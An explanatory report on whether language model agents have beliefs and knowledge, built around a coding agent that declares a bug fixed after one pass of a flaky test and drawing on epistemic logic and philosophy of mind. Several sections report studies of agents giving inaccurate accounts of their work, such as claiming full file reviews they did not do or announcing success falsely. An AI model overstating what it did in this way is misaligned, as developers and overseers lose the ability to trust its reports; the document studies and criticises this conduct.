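# Belief and Knowledge in Language Model Agents

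## What a language model agent is, and what belief and knowledge are

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to continue whatever text it receives. A language model agent is such a program running in a loop. It reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as running a command or searching the web, reads the result, and chooses again. These agents now work alone for long stretches, and the people who rely on them often see only a final report. Whether an agent believes what it reports, and whether it knows it, therefore matters in practice. Philosophers have argued over the nature of belief and knowledge since Plato, but most of the relevant experiments on language models date from 2025 and 2026.

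Suppose an online shop sometimes charges a customer twice for one order, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent finds a suspicious function, edits it, and runs the test that checks for double charges. The test passes, the agent reports that the bug is fixed, and the developer moves on. But the test sometimes passes while the bug is still there. Programmers call such a test flaky, which *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) defines as both passing and failing on the same version of the code. What did the agent believe when it wrote its report, what did it know, and what should it have done?

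Reports of this kind are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of the work. In 37% of the reports, the records contradicted or did not support at least one claim. They also collected 339 claims that agents had taken back after a user objected, and 69% of these overstated what the work had achieved. In one session, a rebuilt plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real service. The agent assured the user that the program would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try. The agent may sometimes have written the unreliable test itself. In *Beyond Test Presence* (2026), an automatic scan flagged agent-written tests as possibly flaky about 1.4 times as often as human-written ones.

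### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which a model might rate "be" the most likely continuation. Software then picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. Repeating this process produces every answer, plan and report.

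A neural network computes these probabilities. It consists of layers of simple units with connections between them, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds the products, transforms the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers that units pass along while the network processes a text are called activations. They are temporary and differ from text to text.

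Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token in text and code that often runs to trillions of words, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Developers then train the model on example conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that it follows instructions and tends to give helpful and honest replies. For mathematics and code, they may also reward the model when an automatic check accepts its answer to a problem. Millière and Buckner point out that how a network learned does not settle what it can do, since training to predict text may have given it abilities that "predicting text" describes badly.

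After training, the weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next, so anything particular to the job has to reach the model through its context, the text it can read at the time. The coding agent draws on its weights for programming in general, but it can find out that the shop's test passed a minute ago only from its context. An instance is one run of the model, made up of the weights and a particular context. The same weights can serve thousands of instances at once, and one may be reading that a test passed while another reads that it failed, so we need to be careful when we ask what "the model" believes.

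### From a model to an agent

The model alone keeps nothing between calls. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) represent it as a function that takes a prompt and returns an answer, and is itself unchanged. A chatbot seems to remember the conversation because the surrounding software resends the earlier turns with each new message.

That surrounding software, the harness, also turns a model into an agent. In the shop's case, it puts the developer's request and a list of available tools into the context. The model outputs a request to open a file, and the harness opens it and adds its contents to the context. The model then outputs an edit, which the harness applies. Next, the model outputs a request to run the test, and the harness runs it and adds the word "passed" to the context. The loop stops when the model outputs a final message instead of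 another request.

Long jobs can outgrow the context, so many agents also have a memory, such as a notes file, a summary of earlier work, or a database that the harness can search. A later instance then depends on what an earlier one wrote down. If the notes contain "double-charge bug fixed" but don't mention that this was based on a single test run, the next instance will read the fix as a settled fact and won't see how little evidence supports it.

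Engineers call anything with this loop an "agent". Philosophers often require more. Millière and Buckner report one proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help it reach a goal over several steps. Many language model agents arguably meet that standard, but meeting it doesn't show whether they have beliefs.

### Belief and credence

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives mundane examples, such as the beliefs that we have heads and that there is a coffee mug on the desk. A person can believe the mug is there without thinking about it. The word in this sense implies neither religious conviction nor the doubt it conveys in "I believe the shop closes at six".

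Beliefs are alike mostly in what they do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. If she lacked either the desire or the belief, she would not go. She would still go if somebody had already drunk the last beer, because a false belief affects behavior just as a true one does. The encyclopedia also describes an experiment in which researchers gave some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, and misinformed half of each group about which they had. Believing that they were getting nicotine reduced the smokers' cravings more than the nicotine did.

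A belief, then, is a state that represents the world as being a certain way, can be false, and guides reasoning and action. Millière and Buckner's example of a frog shows what the second condition requires. Flies usually cause a certain nerve state in the frog, and bees occasionally cause it. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog can never be wrong. For error to be possible, there must be something the state is supposed to track, which evolution might settle for a frog and training might settle for a network. So a pattern of activations that tends to appear when tests pass is not, on that basis alone, a belief about tests.

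Beliefs also differ from goals, even when they have the same content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, while a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way someone wants it. The coding agent is trying to stop the double charges, and it may believe that they have stopped. If customers are still paying twice, the agent should give up that belief and keep working toward the goal.

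Belief can come in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who packs an umbrella without really expecting rain might have a credence of 0.3 in rain. For the shop, suppose that edits like this one fix the bug half the time, and that the flaky test always passes when the bug is gone and passes half the time when it is not. Out of 100 such edits, 50 fix the bug and pass the test. The other 50 don't fix it, but 25 of them pass anyway. So 50 of the 75 passes come from edits that fixed the bug, and after one pass a sensible credence in the fix is about 0.67, which is too low to state outright that the bug is fixed.

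### Knowledge, and why it needs truth

Knowing is factive, which means that nobody can know something false. "She believed the shop was open, but it was closed" makes sense, but replacing "believed" with "knew" makes the sentence contradict itself, unless the speaker is joking or means that she felt sure. If the double charges continue, the agent did not know that the bug was fixed, however reasonable its belief was.

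A true belief is not always knowledge. A person who correctly guesses that a coin landed heads did not know it. People disagree about what else knowledge requires, and a variation on the shop's case shows why. If the edit did fix the bug, the report is true, but the one test run behind it might well have come out the same if the edit had done nothing. Yang and colleagues drew a similar distinction when they sorted reports, separating claims that conflicted with the evidence from claims that went beyond it. They note that a claim that lacks enough support is not necessarily false. Whether or not the edit worked, the agent was in a far better position to know that the test had passed once, because that result was in its context.

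Because an agent can be wrong, we need to distinguish what it believes from what it knows. Belief helps explain what the agent did. If it has beliefs at all, the natural explanation for why it stopped work and wrote a confident report is that it believed the bug was gone. This explanation works even if the bug survived, in which case the agent could not have known it was gone. Knowledge matters to the developer, who wants to rely on the report without repeating the work. It also matters to the agent, though less directly, because a false belief can seem true to the agent that holds it, and an agent that treats everything it believes as established has no reason to check anything.

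The agent could have checked the test with little effort. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a collection of software bugs for evaluating agents, ran every test ten times and kept only those that passed every time. On the numbers above, ten passes in a row would raise the credence from 0.67 to about 0.999 if the runs are independent of one another. The agent could also have run the old code to see whether the test could catch the bug. But repetition only deals with flakiness, and a test that gives the same result every time can still miss a mistake. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) found that about a quarter of the fixes by Claude Opus 4.8 that passed every test were wrong on some input the tests did not cover. The agent should therefore have said only, "The test passed once, and I have not checked whether it is reliable." That would have been true in both versions of the case, and the developer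 could have decided what to do about it.

### Where an agent's belief might be

So far this report has used "the agent believed" as a manner of speaking. Researchers have looked in four places to find out whether it is more than that.

The most obvious evidence of what an agent believes is what it says, but what it says can differ from the information in its context. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though they counted a file as covered if a single distinctive line of it reached the context. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 covered every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely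 claimed to have done so in another 39.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) instead compares claims of success with the actual state of the system the agent worked on. On a set of tasks with personal apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly announced completion. The reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the worst rate on another set, at 79%. The shop's agent would pass the check of Smyth and colleagues, since it did everything it said it did, but would fail this one if the bug survived. Neither check distinguishes a mistaken agent from one whose words never expressed a belief. Partly for such reasons, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) adopts the view that a single verbal report is not enough evidence to attribute a belief.

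Activations are a second candidate. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as "true" or "false" from the network's activations, and use it to test whether the coding agent's activations mark the bug as fixed while it writes the report. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but to show that the network uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

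An agent's choices can also be evidence of what it believes. An agent that writes "fixed" and then adds a safeguard against double charges is acting as if it had doubts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a method. The method is to give a model many different prompts about the same case, infer one hidden degree of belief from all the responses, and test how well that number reproduces each response. If the model's behaviour is inconsistent across prompts, no single number will reproduce all the responses well.

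Finally, the agent can keep a written record. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) stores the opinions of simulated people as credences in a structure outside the language model. The model puts the current credence into words and interprets what others say, but only a fixed rule of probability changes the credence. Such a record is easy to inspect, but it is less clear whether it holds the agent's beliefs. A diary can contain things its owner no longer believes, and a notes file that the harness never reads back has no effect on what the agent does.

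The four can disagree. The agent may sound confident in its report while a probe suggests doubt, and it may run the test again even though "fixed" is already in its notes. Which of the four counts as the agent's belief depends on one's theory of belief.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether an agent has beliefs depends on what kind of system it is. Older writers credited thermostats and chess computers with beliefs only on the most permissive theories of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that language models might have beliefs on a wider range of theories.

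Whether an agent has beliefs is a separate question from how accurate, consistent and responsive to evidence those beliefs are. People hold plenty of beliefs that do badly on all three. A weather program can assign excellent probabilities to rain without anyone supposing that it believes it will rain, so a high accuracy score does not by itself show that a system has beliefs.

Whether any of the beliefs amount to knowledge is a further question, because a belief can be sensibly formed but true only by luck, as in the version of the case where the edit happened to work. The developer can object to the report without answering these questions. Even if a language model believes nothing, one pass of an unreliable test does not support the sentence "the bug is fixed".

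## How epistemic logic separates knowledge from belief

Epistemic logic is the part of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. Georg Henrik von Wright began its formal study in 1951. In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Jaakko Hintikka proposed that an agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot rule out, and most later work builds on this idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but cannot see it. The hen in the yard clucks all the time, and the dog never barks. Zoe knows there is a hen, because every situation that fits what she hears has a hen in it. She does not know whether there is a dog, because only some of those situations have one.

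### The coding case in three worlds

Logicians call these situations possible worlds. The coding agent's case needs only three, because the shop's flaky test always passes when the bug is gone:

- World 1: the code is right and the test passes.
- World 2: the code is wrong and the test passes.
- World 3: the code is wrong and the test fails.

A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, an accessibility relation and a valuation. We can picture the accessibility relation as arrows that run from one world to another if an agent in the first could not rule out being in the second. The valuation lists the worlds in which each basic statement is true. If p stands for "the code is right" and q for "the test passes", then p is true in World 1 only, and q is true in Worlds 1 and 2.

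Before the test runs, the agent cannot rule out any world, so arrows run from every world to every world. Once it has read "passed", it can tell a pass from a failure but cannot tell right code from wrong code that passed by luck. Worlds 1 and 2 now have arrows to each other and to themselves, and World 3 has an arrow only to itself.

The formula Kp ("the agent knows that p") is true at a world if p is true at every world that the knowledge arrows from it lead to. Belief has its own arrows, which lead to the worlds that fit what the agent believes, and Bp ("the agent believes that p") follows the same rule with those arrows. Any difference between knowledge and belief therefore has to come from the arrows.

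After a pass, the agent knows q, because q is true in both worlds it cannot rule out. Even if the agent is in World 1, where the code is right, it does not know p, because p is false in World 2. It does not know that the code is wrong either. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) points out that "the agent knows p or does not know p" is always true, while "the agent knows p or knows not-p" is often false.

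Now suppose the agent assumes that tests are reliable, so it finds World 1 more plausible than World 2. Its belief arrows from both worlds then lead only to World 1, where the code is right, so in both worlds it believes that the code is right. That belief is false in World 2, which is possible because World 2 has no belief arrow to itself.

### The axioms, and who disputes them

Logicians describe knowledge and belief by the general principles, or axioms, that they satisfy. Each axiom below holds in every model built on a given arrangement of arrows exactly when the arrows meet a corresponding condition.

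| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Kp → p | What the agent knows is true | Every world has an arrow to itself |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both a statement and its negation | Every world has an arrow to at least one world |
| 4 | Kp → KKp | If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it | If arrows run from x to y and from y to z, one runs from x to z |
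| 5 | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | If the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not | If arrows run from x to y and from x to z, one runs from y to z |

Axiom T, for example, holds when every world has an arrow to itself. The actual world is then among those in which p must be true for an agent to know p, so nobody can know a falsehood. Axioms 4 and 5 also have versions for belief, with B in place of K.

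The system S5 combines T, 4 and 5, and its arrows sort the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. KD45 replaces T with the weaker D, so it allows false beliefs but not contradictory ones. Many logicians use S5 for knowledge, which has to be true, and KD45 for belief, which only has to be consistent. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) takes this standard approach.

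Philosophers have objected to axiom 4 and, more often, to axiom 5. Timothy Williamson argues that 4 fails for knowledge based on slightly inexact observation, because such knowledge needs a margin for error and knowing that one knows would need a further margin. Hintikka rejected 5, which requires an agent to know about all of its own ignorance. S5 requires the arrows between states to run both ways, but Hintikka's run only one way. He counted a state in which the agent has learned more as an alternative to its present state, but not the reverse, because an agent that has learned more is no longer in the position of knowing less.

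For a coding agent, axiom 5 means that whenever the agent does not know that its fix works, it knows that it does not know. An agent that wrongly thinks it has verified the fix is a counterexample.

### Revising a belief when a bug report arrives

Suppose the shop deploys the fix and a customer complains of being charged twice. The agent believed the code was right and now has to change its mind. Logicians model this by ranking the worlds from most to least plausible. The agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds it has not ruled out. An agent that trusts tests might start with Worlds 1 and 3 tied at the top, since the test gives the correct verdict in both, and World 2 below them. At that stage it has no belief about whether the code is right. When the test passes, the agent rules out World 3, which leaves World 1 alone at the top.

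Public announcement logic treats new information as ruling out worlds. The encyclopedia entry *Dynamic epistemic logic* traces this field to a system that Jan Plaza published in 1989. The formula [q!]Kq means that if someone truthfully announces q to everybody, the agent knows q afterwards. To check whether the formula is true, we delete every world in which q is false and see whether the agent knows q in the model that remains. If the customer's complaint is beyond doubt, it rules out World 1. Only World 2 is left, so the agent knows that the code is wrong. The agent also learns, without being told, that the test can pass on wrong code.

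But the customer may have misread an old statement, so deleting World 1 is too drastic, because the agent could never get it back. The agent can instead keep both worlds and rank World 2 above World 1. It then believes that the code is wrong but doesn't know it. If the customer writes again to say that the second charge dates from last month, the agent can reverse the order.

The best-known general theory of such changes is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Hendricks and Symons say in *Where's the bridge* (2006) that Gärdenfors's 1988 account of belief revision set the stage for many later models of how knowledge changes. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all its logical consequences. When the agent revises this set by a new sentence, the revised set must contain that sentence, and it must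 be consistent unless the sentence contradicts itself. If the new sentence is consistent with the agent's existing beliefs, the agent keeps them all and adds the sentence, along with everything that follows from the old and new beliefs together.

When new information conflicts with an agent's beliefs, the agent has to give up at least one of them, and logic alone does not determine which. The coding agent believed that the test had passed, that the code was right, and that a pass means the code is right. The complaint forces it to give up the second belief and at least one of the other two. The plausibility order determines what else it gives up. Since the test passed in both of the remaining worlds, the agent still believes that the test passed but no longer believes that a pass means the code is right.

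AGM revision always accepts the new sentence, so an agent that reads web pages and strangers' bug reports has to decide whether to trust them before it revises. The ranking also leaves out how much more plausible one world is than another. On the figures used earlier, World 1 is twice as probable as World 2 after one pass. The ranking would be the same if World 1 were a thousand times as probable, but only then would it be reasonable to report "the bug is fixed". Bayesian revision keeps this information because it works with credences.

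Some true statements become false when the agent accepts them. Suppose the developer writes, "The code is wrong, and you don't know it." This may be true when the agent reads it, but the second half becomes false once the agent learns from it that the code is wrong. Fagin and colleagues note the same problem for a database that receives facts about its own knowledge.

### Why the two can collapse into one

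Most of the disagreement over how to combine knowledge and belief comes from a short proof. It has four assumptions, all of which seem reasonable at first:

- Kp → Bp: the agent believes whatever it knows.
- ¬(Bp ∧ B¬p): the agent does not believe both a statement and its negation.
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp: if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not (axiom 5).
- Bp → BKp: if the agent believes something, it believes that it knows it.

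The last assumption fits confident belief, which feels like knowledge to the person who has it. Now suppose an agent believes p but does not know it.

1. Since it does not know p, it knows that it does not know p (K¬Kp).
2. Since it believes whatever it knows, it believes that it does not know p (B¬Kp).
3. Since it believes p, it believes that it knows p (BKp).
4. It therefore believes both that it knows p and that it does not, which contradicts the assumption that its beliefs are consistent.

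So if the agent believes p, it knows p, and knowledge and belief are the same thing. Since knowledge has to be true, the agent has no false beliefs. If the coding agent believed after one pass that the bug was gone, the bug would have to be gone.

Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann stated this result in 1986. Wiebe van der Hoek later showed that in standard Kripke models, giving up any one of the four assumptions prevents the collapse. Hardly anyone gives up consistency, because an agent that believed a contradiction and everything that follows from its beliefs would believe every statement. The schools disagree about which of the other three to give up.

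Kraus and Lehmann gave up Bp → BKp, as did Yoram Moses and Yoav Shoham. The three-world model above does the same. After the pass, the agent believes that the code is right and also believes that it does not know this, because even in World 1 it could not rule out World 2. This describes a careful agent that would write "probably fixed, not verified". Frans Voorbraak showed in 1993 that the other three assumptions on their own imply BKp → Kp, so an agent that believes it knows something does know it. The proof is the one above, starting from BKp. Giving up Bp → BKp is therefore a poor choice for modelling language model agents, because it still rules out an overconfident agent that sincerely but wrongly writes "I have verified the fix".

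Others, including Wolfgang Lenzen and Stalnaker, give up axiom 5. Stalnaker's *On logics of knowledge and belief* keeps Bp → BKp and uses S4.2, a logic of knowledge weaker than S5. It also defines believing p as not knowing that one does not know p (Bp = ¬K¬Kp). One direction of this equivalence follows from assumptions already made. If the agent believes p, it believes that it knows p. By consistency, it does not believe that it does not know p, so it does not know that either. The other direction follows if the agent always knows when it does not believe something.

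The coding case fits Stalnaker's logic if we remove the arrow from World 1 to World 2, so that World 1 has an arrow only to itself while World 2 still has an arrow to World 1. The result models an agent that is confidently wrong. In World 2, the agent believes that the code is right and that it knows this, but both beliefs are false. It also does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because it cannot rule out World 1, where it would know that the code is right.

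In World 1, the model counts the agent as knowing that the code is right after a single run of a flaky test. Many philosophers would say the agent was just lucky, for the same reasons as in Edmund Gettier's famous cases. *Logic and topology for knowledge, knowability, and belief* (2017) makes a related criticism of Stalnaker's principles, arguing that they seem plausible only because they fail to distinguish the evidence an agent has from the evidence it could get. In World 1, ten more test runs would support the fix, but the agent has not done them.

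Halpern, in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief* (1996), keeps S5 and attributes the collapse to Kp → Bp. He accepts this principle for plain statements about the world, such as "the code is right". But he points out that the usual arguments for it do not address statements about the agent's own knowledge, such as "I do not know that the code is right", and the collapse depends on applying the principle to these. His alternative uses the set of all worlds the agent cannot rule out and a smaller set within it, to which the agent gives probability 1. The agent knows what is true throughout the larger set and believes what is true throughout the smaller one. He evaluates the agent's beliefs about its own knowledge as if the smaller set contained every world the agent cannot rule out.

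In the coding case, the larger set is Worlds 1 and 2, and the smaller set is World 1. If World 2 is actual, the agent falsely believes that the code is right and believes that it knows this. It also knows that it does not know the code is right, but it does not believe that it lacks this knowledge. This odd combination makes some sense if K describes what the agent's information supports and B describes how things seem to the agent. Belief here requires certainty, so an agent with a credence of 0.67 in the fix would not believe in it. Halpern prefers, on practical grounds, to give up Bp → BKp, but he thinks the best choice depends on the application. For an agent that can wrongly claim to have checked its work, Stalnaker's logic and Halpern's restricted version of Kp → Bp are the better candidates.

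### What a machine's local state rules out

So far we have stipulated which worlds the agent can rule out. Fagin and colleagues give a general way to work this out for machines. At any moment, each agent has a local state, which contains all the information it can access. Everything else that matters belongs to the environment. A run is one complete way the whole system could develop over time, and the analyst first specifies which runs are possible. An agent knows p at a given moment if p is true at every moment of every possible run at which the agent has the same local state. Sharing a local state divides moments into non-overlapping groups, so this kind of knowledge satisfies S5.

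The analyst ascribes this kind of knowledge from outside, and the agent need not be able to compute what it knows or answer questions about it. Fagin and colleagues even find it useful to ascribe knowledge to wires. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasts such approaches with the view, then standard in AI, that a machine knows a fact only if it stores a sentence stating the fact or could derive one from the sentences it stores. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, define knowledge by how the machine's state correlates with its environment, and show that S5 can then hold without any stored sentences. A neural network, which has no list of stored sentences, could therefore know things in this sense.

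Fagin and colleagues warn that it can be hard to decide what belongs in an agent's local state, and ask whether a poker player's should include his unhappy childhood. A language model's choice of next action depends on its weights, its context and perhaps a random draw. The activations add no information, since the network computes them from the weights and the context. A notes file that the agent has not opened in this session is best treated as part of the environment, because the model would choose the same next action whatever the file contained. If we instead counted the whole agent, files included, as the thing that knows, it would know that a test is flaky as soon as this was written in one of its files, even if no instance ever read that file.

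The agent cannot tell from its weights whether this particular test passed, but the weights can carry information about the world in general, to the extent that training in a different world would have produced different weights.

If the local state is the weights plus the context, the coding agent does not know that its code is right, since the same context could arise with wrong code. Whether it knows that the test passed depends on which runs the analyst allows. If the analyst allows a run in which the harness writes "passed" after a test has crashed, the agent does not know that the test passed. The definition counts every allowed run, however unlikely, so an analyst who allows every conceivable fault will conclude that the agent knows almost nothing about the outside world.

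An agent can also lose this kind of knowledge. *What Can Machines Know* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi, 1986) points out that an agent that never forgets generally needs unlimited memory. Once the note "double-charge bug fixed" has replaced the test record in the agent's context, the agent can no longer tell whether the test was run once, ten times or not at all.

Fagin and colleagues apply their definition to a knowledge base, a system that receives information and answers questions about it. If everything it is told is true, the world does not change, and a few other conditions hold, the knowledge base knows exactly what follows logically from that information. It should answer "yes" if it knows the statement it is asked about, "no" if it knows the negation, and "I don't know" otherwise. A coding agent is in a similar position, but its tools can return false results, and other programmers can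 change the code after the test has run. Because such stored information can be false, some researchers treat it as belief and model it with KD45.

An agent may never discover that a belief of this kind is false. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* calls an assumption about what the parts of a system know internally consistent if nothing they ever encounter contradicts it. If the shop's agent ends its session before anyone complains, it can treat the fix as known and never encounter contrary evidence.

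### Logical omniscience

On all these accounts, an agent knows every logical truth and everything that follows from what it knows, however distantly. If p is true in every world the agent cannot rule out, and q follows from p, then q is true in all those worlds too. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and it affects belief in the same way.

The problem is serious for a coding agent. Suppose its context contains all the code that handles payments and a full description of the payment service. The answer to whether an order can lead to two charges then follows from what the agent has read. Either World 1 or World 2 therefore contains a hidden contradiction, and a logically omniscient agent would know which without running any test. The wrong fixes in Ma and colleagues' study suggest that real agents do not know this.

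Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962. He suggested that someone who knows p but denies a consequence of p holds a position that is "indefensible" given what they know, though not irrational. Critics replied that "indefensible" describes a flaw in the statement, when the real limit is the person's ability to reason. Hintikka later proposed impossible worlds, which contain contradictions that the agent has not noticed. The coding agent can then still consider World 2 possible even if the text of the code rules it out. But if anything can be true in an impossible world, the axioms of knowledge no longer hold, so supporters have to specify which impossible worlds to allow.

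In awareness logic, an agent implicitly knows everything that follows from its information, but explicitly knows only the part it is aware of. The coding agent may implicitly know that a retry after a timeout charges the customer again, even if it has never considered this. The logic does not specify what awareness is. For a language model, being aware of a statement could mean that it appears in the context, that the activations represent it, or that the model would state it if asked. A model may meet some of these conditions but not others.

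Another reply accounts for the agent's limited computation. *Algorithmic Knowledge*, by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, divides the agent's local state into data and an algorithm. Given a statement and the data, the algorithm outputs "Yes" (the agent knows it), "No" (the agent does not know it) or "?" (the agent cannot work out whether it knows it). The agent has algorithmic knowledge of the statement if the output is "Yes". An expert and a novice at blackjack can see the same cards but differ in algorithmic knowledge, because the expert has a better algorithm. The theory avoids omniscience because an agent need not know the consequences of what it knows.

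This suits language model agents well. The context can serve as the data, and the weights and the procedure for choosing tokens can together serve as the algorithm. The theory also allows for reasoning in steps, since Halpern and colleagues spread a long computation over several successive local states. A model that works through the payment code in writing adds each conclusion to its context and can use it in the next step. It may find the second charge this way without receiving any new information about the shop. The algorithm's answer can also depend on the statement's wording, as a language model's answer often does. However, in the theory the same statement and data always produce the same answer, while a model that picks tokens at random may say "Yes" on one attempt and "No" on the next.

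Algorithmic knowledge, as Halpern and colleagues define it, can be false. They acknowledge that it is really a kind of belief, because a faulty algorithm can answer "Yes" when the agent's information does not support the statement. An algorithm's answers guarantee knowledge only if it is sound, meaning its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an algorithm that always answers "?" never makes a mistake. Halpern and colleagues connect soundness with rationality, and expertise with how rarely the algorithm answers "?". The coding agent that reported a fix after one pass in effect answered "Yes" when its context did not rule out World 2. A sound algorithm with no better way to analyse the code would have answered "?".

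## Philosophical arguments for and against belief in language models

A logician who writes Bp has already assumed that the agent has beliefs. The logic describes how those beliefs fit together, but not what it takes for a person or a machine to have beliefs. Philosophers disagree about that, and their theories differ on whether the coding agent that reports its bug fixed after one pass of a flaky test believes that the bug is fixed.

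### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if it behaves in complex ways that beliefs and desires explain best. Its internal processes matter only through their effect on its behavior. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them.

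If the coding agent wants to end the double charges, stopping work makes sense only if the bug is gone, so an interpretationist can credit the agent with believing that it is fixed. But the agent's actions would also make sense if it wanted the developer's approval and believed that a confident report would earn it. An interpreter can rarely decide between such combinations of desire and belief from one episode. They would want to see what the agent does when nobody will read the report, or when it learns that the test is flaky.

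Interpretationists had little action to interpret in chatbots that only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person whose whole life took place in text could still have beliefs, and that coding agents now break a goal into parts, edit many files and try again when a plan fails. They also note that the user sets the agent's goals, that each session may start without any memory of the last, and that training may have left the agent with conflicting dispositions. The conflicting dispositions seem to be the most serious complication, since a human employee also takes goals from others and a belief that lasts one afternoon is still a belief.

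Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the gravest threat to the case for belief in language models. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change what a model says and does. One reply is that each conversation is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended this view in 2025, and in a comment on the blog pauldfr Goldstein calls it misguided to look for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. On this view, disagreement between two conversations is no stranger than disagreement between two people. But this does not account for an agent that contradicts itself within one conversation. Another reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and lies when its answers vary. That could explain almost any behaviour, so it needs evidence beyond the answers themselves.

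DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to too many machines. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses intelligently by looking up each reply in a giant database of all possible exchanges. It behaves as if it has beliefs, but few people would say that it has any. Interpretationists can accept that it does, or they can restrict how the behaviour may be produced, but the second option gives up the claim that behaviour is enough for belief. Language models do not work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Block's example is therefore a stronger objection to interpretationism than to the claim that language models have beliefs.

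### Belief as an inner representation

Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that belief requires an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and has the right effects on the rest of the system. Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

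- **Information:** the state carries information about what it represents. From Othello-GPT's activations, probes could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.
- **Causal power:** the state affects what the system does. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the network's next moves changed to suit the altered board.
- **Reasoning:** the state takes part in reasoning that people would recognise as sensible. When GPT-4 judged whether a makeshift object was a mop, it weighed the object's purpose, construction and use much as people do.
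- **Structure:** relations among the states mirror relations among the things they represent. After seeing a few shades of red paired with their numerical colour codes, GPT-3 could match codes to shades of blue.
- **Selection:** a process like evolution gave the state its function. Training is such a process, although it calculates its changes to the weights, while genetic mutations are random.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from this evidence that language models represent the world. They acknowledge contrary results, such as signs that Othello-GPT chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules. The evidence also comes from several systems, some far weaker than current models. It shows that networks of this kind can meet the five conditions, but not that any particular state in a coding agent, such as a state for "the bug is fixed", meets all of them.

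A state that met all five conditions might still not be a belief, because desires, guesses and fictions also represent things. A belief also has to guide what the agent does. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough, and they doubt that a representation counts as a belief if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not another. They still expect representationalists to reach an answer more easily than interpretationists, since researchers can inspect everything inside a network.

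*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, by contrast, argues that in central cases the available tools cannot successfully classify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by the functions it performs. For example, a state that is active whenever the coding agent writes "fixed" might represent what the agent takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve or what the developer hopes to hear. To tell which, we would have to see what the agent does when these three things differ.

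### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever goes on in the brain to produce this. To believe something is likewise to have a pattern of dispositions concerning behaviour, further reasoning and conscious experience, such as a feeling of surprise when the belief turns out to be false.

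Some critics say that a scientific account of belief should describe the mechanism behind a believer's pattern of thought, feeling and action. Schwitzgebel replies that such an account would cover only humans, or perhaps mammals, and would leave out an alien who thought, felt and acted exactly as a human believer does but had different internal machinery. He adds that we care what our friends believe because we care what they will do, feel and infer.

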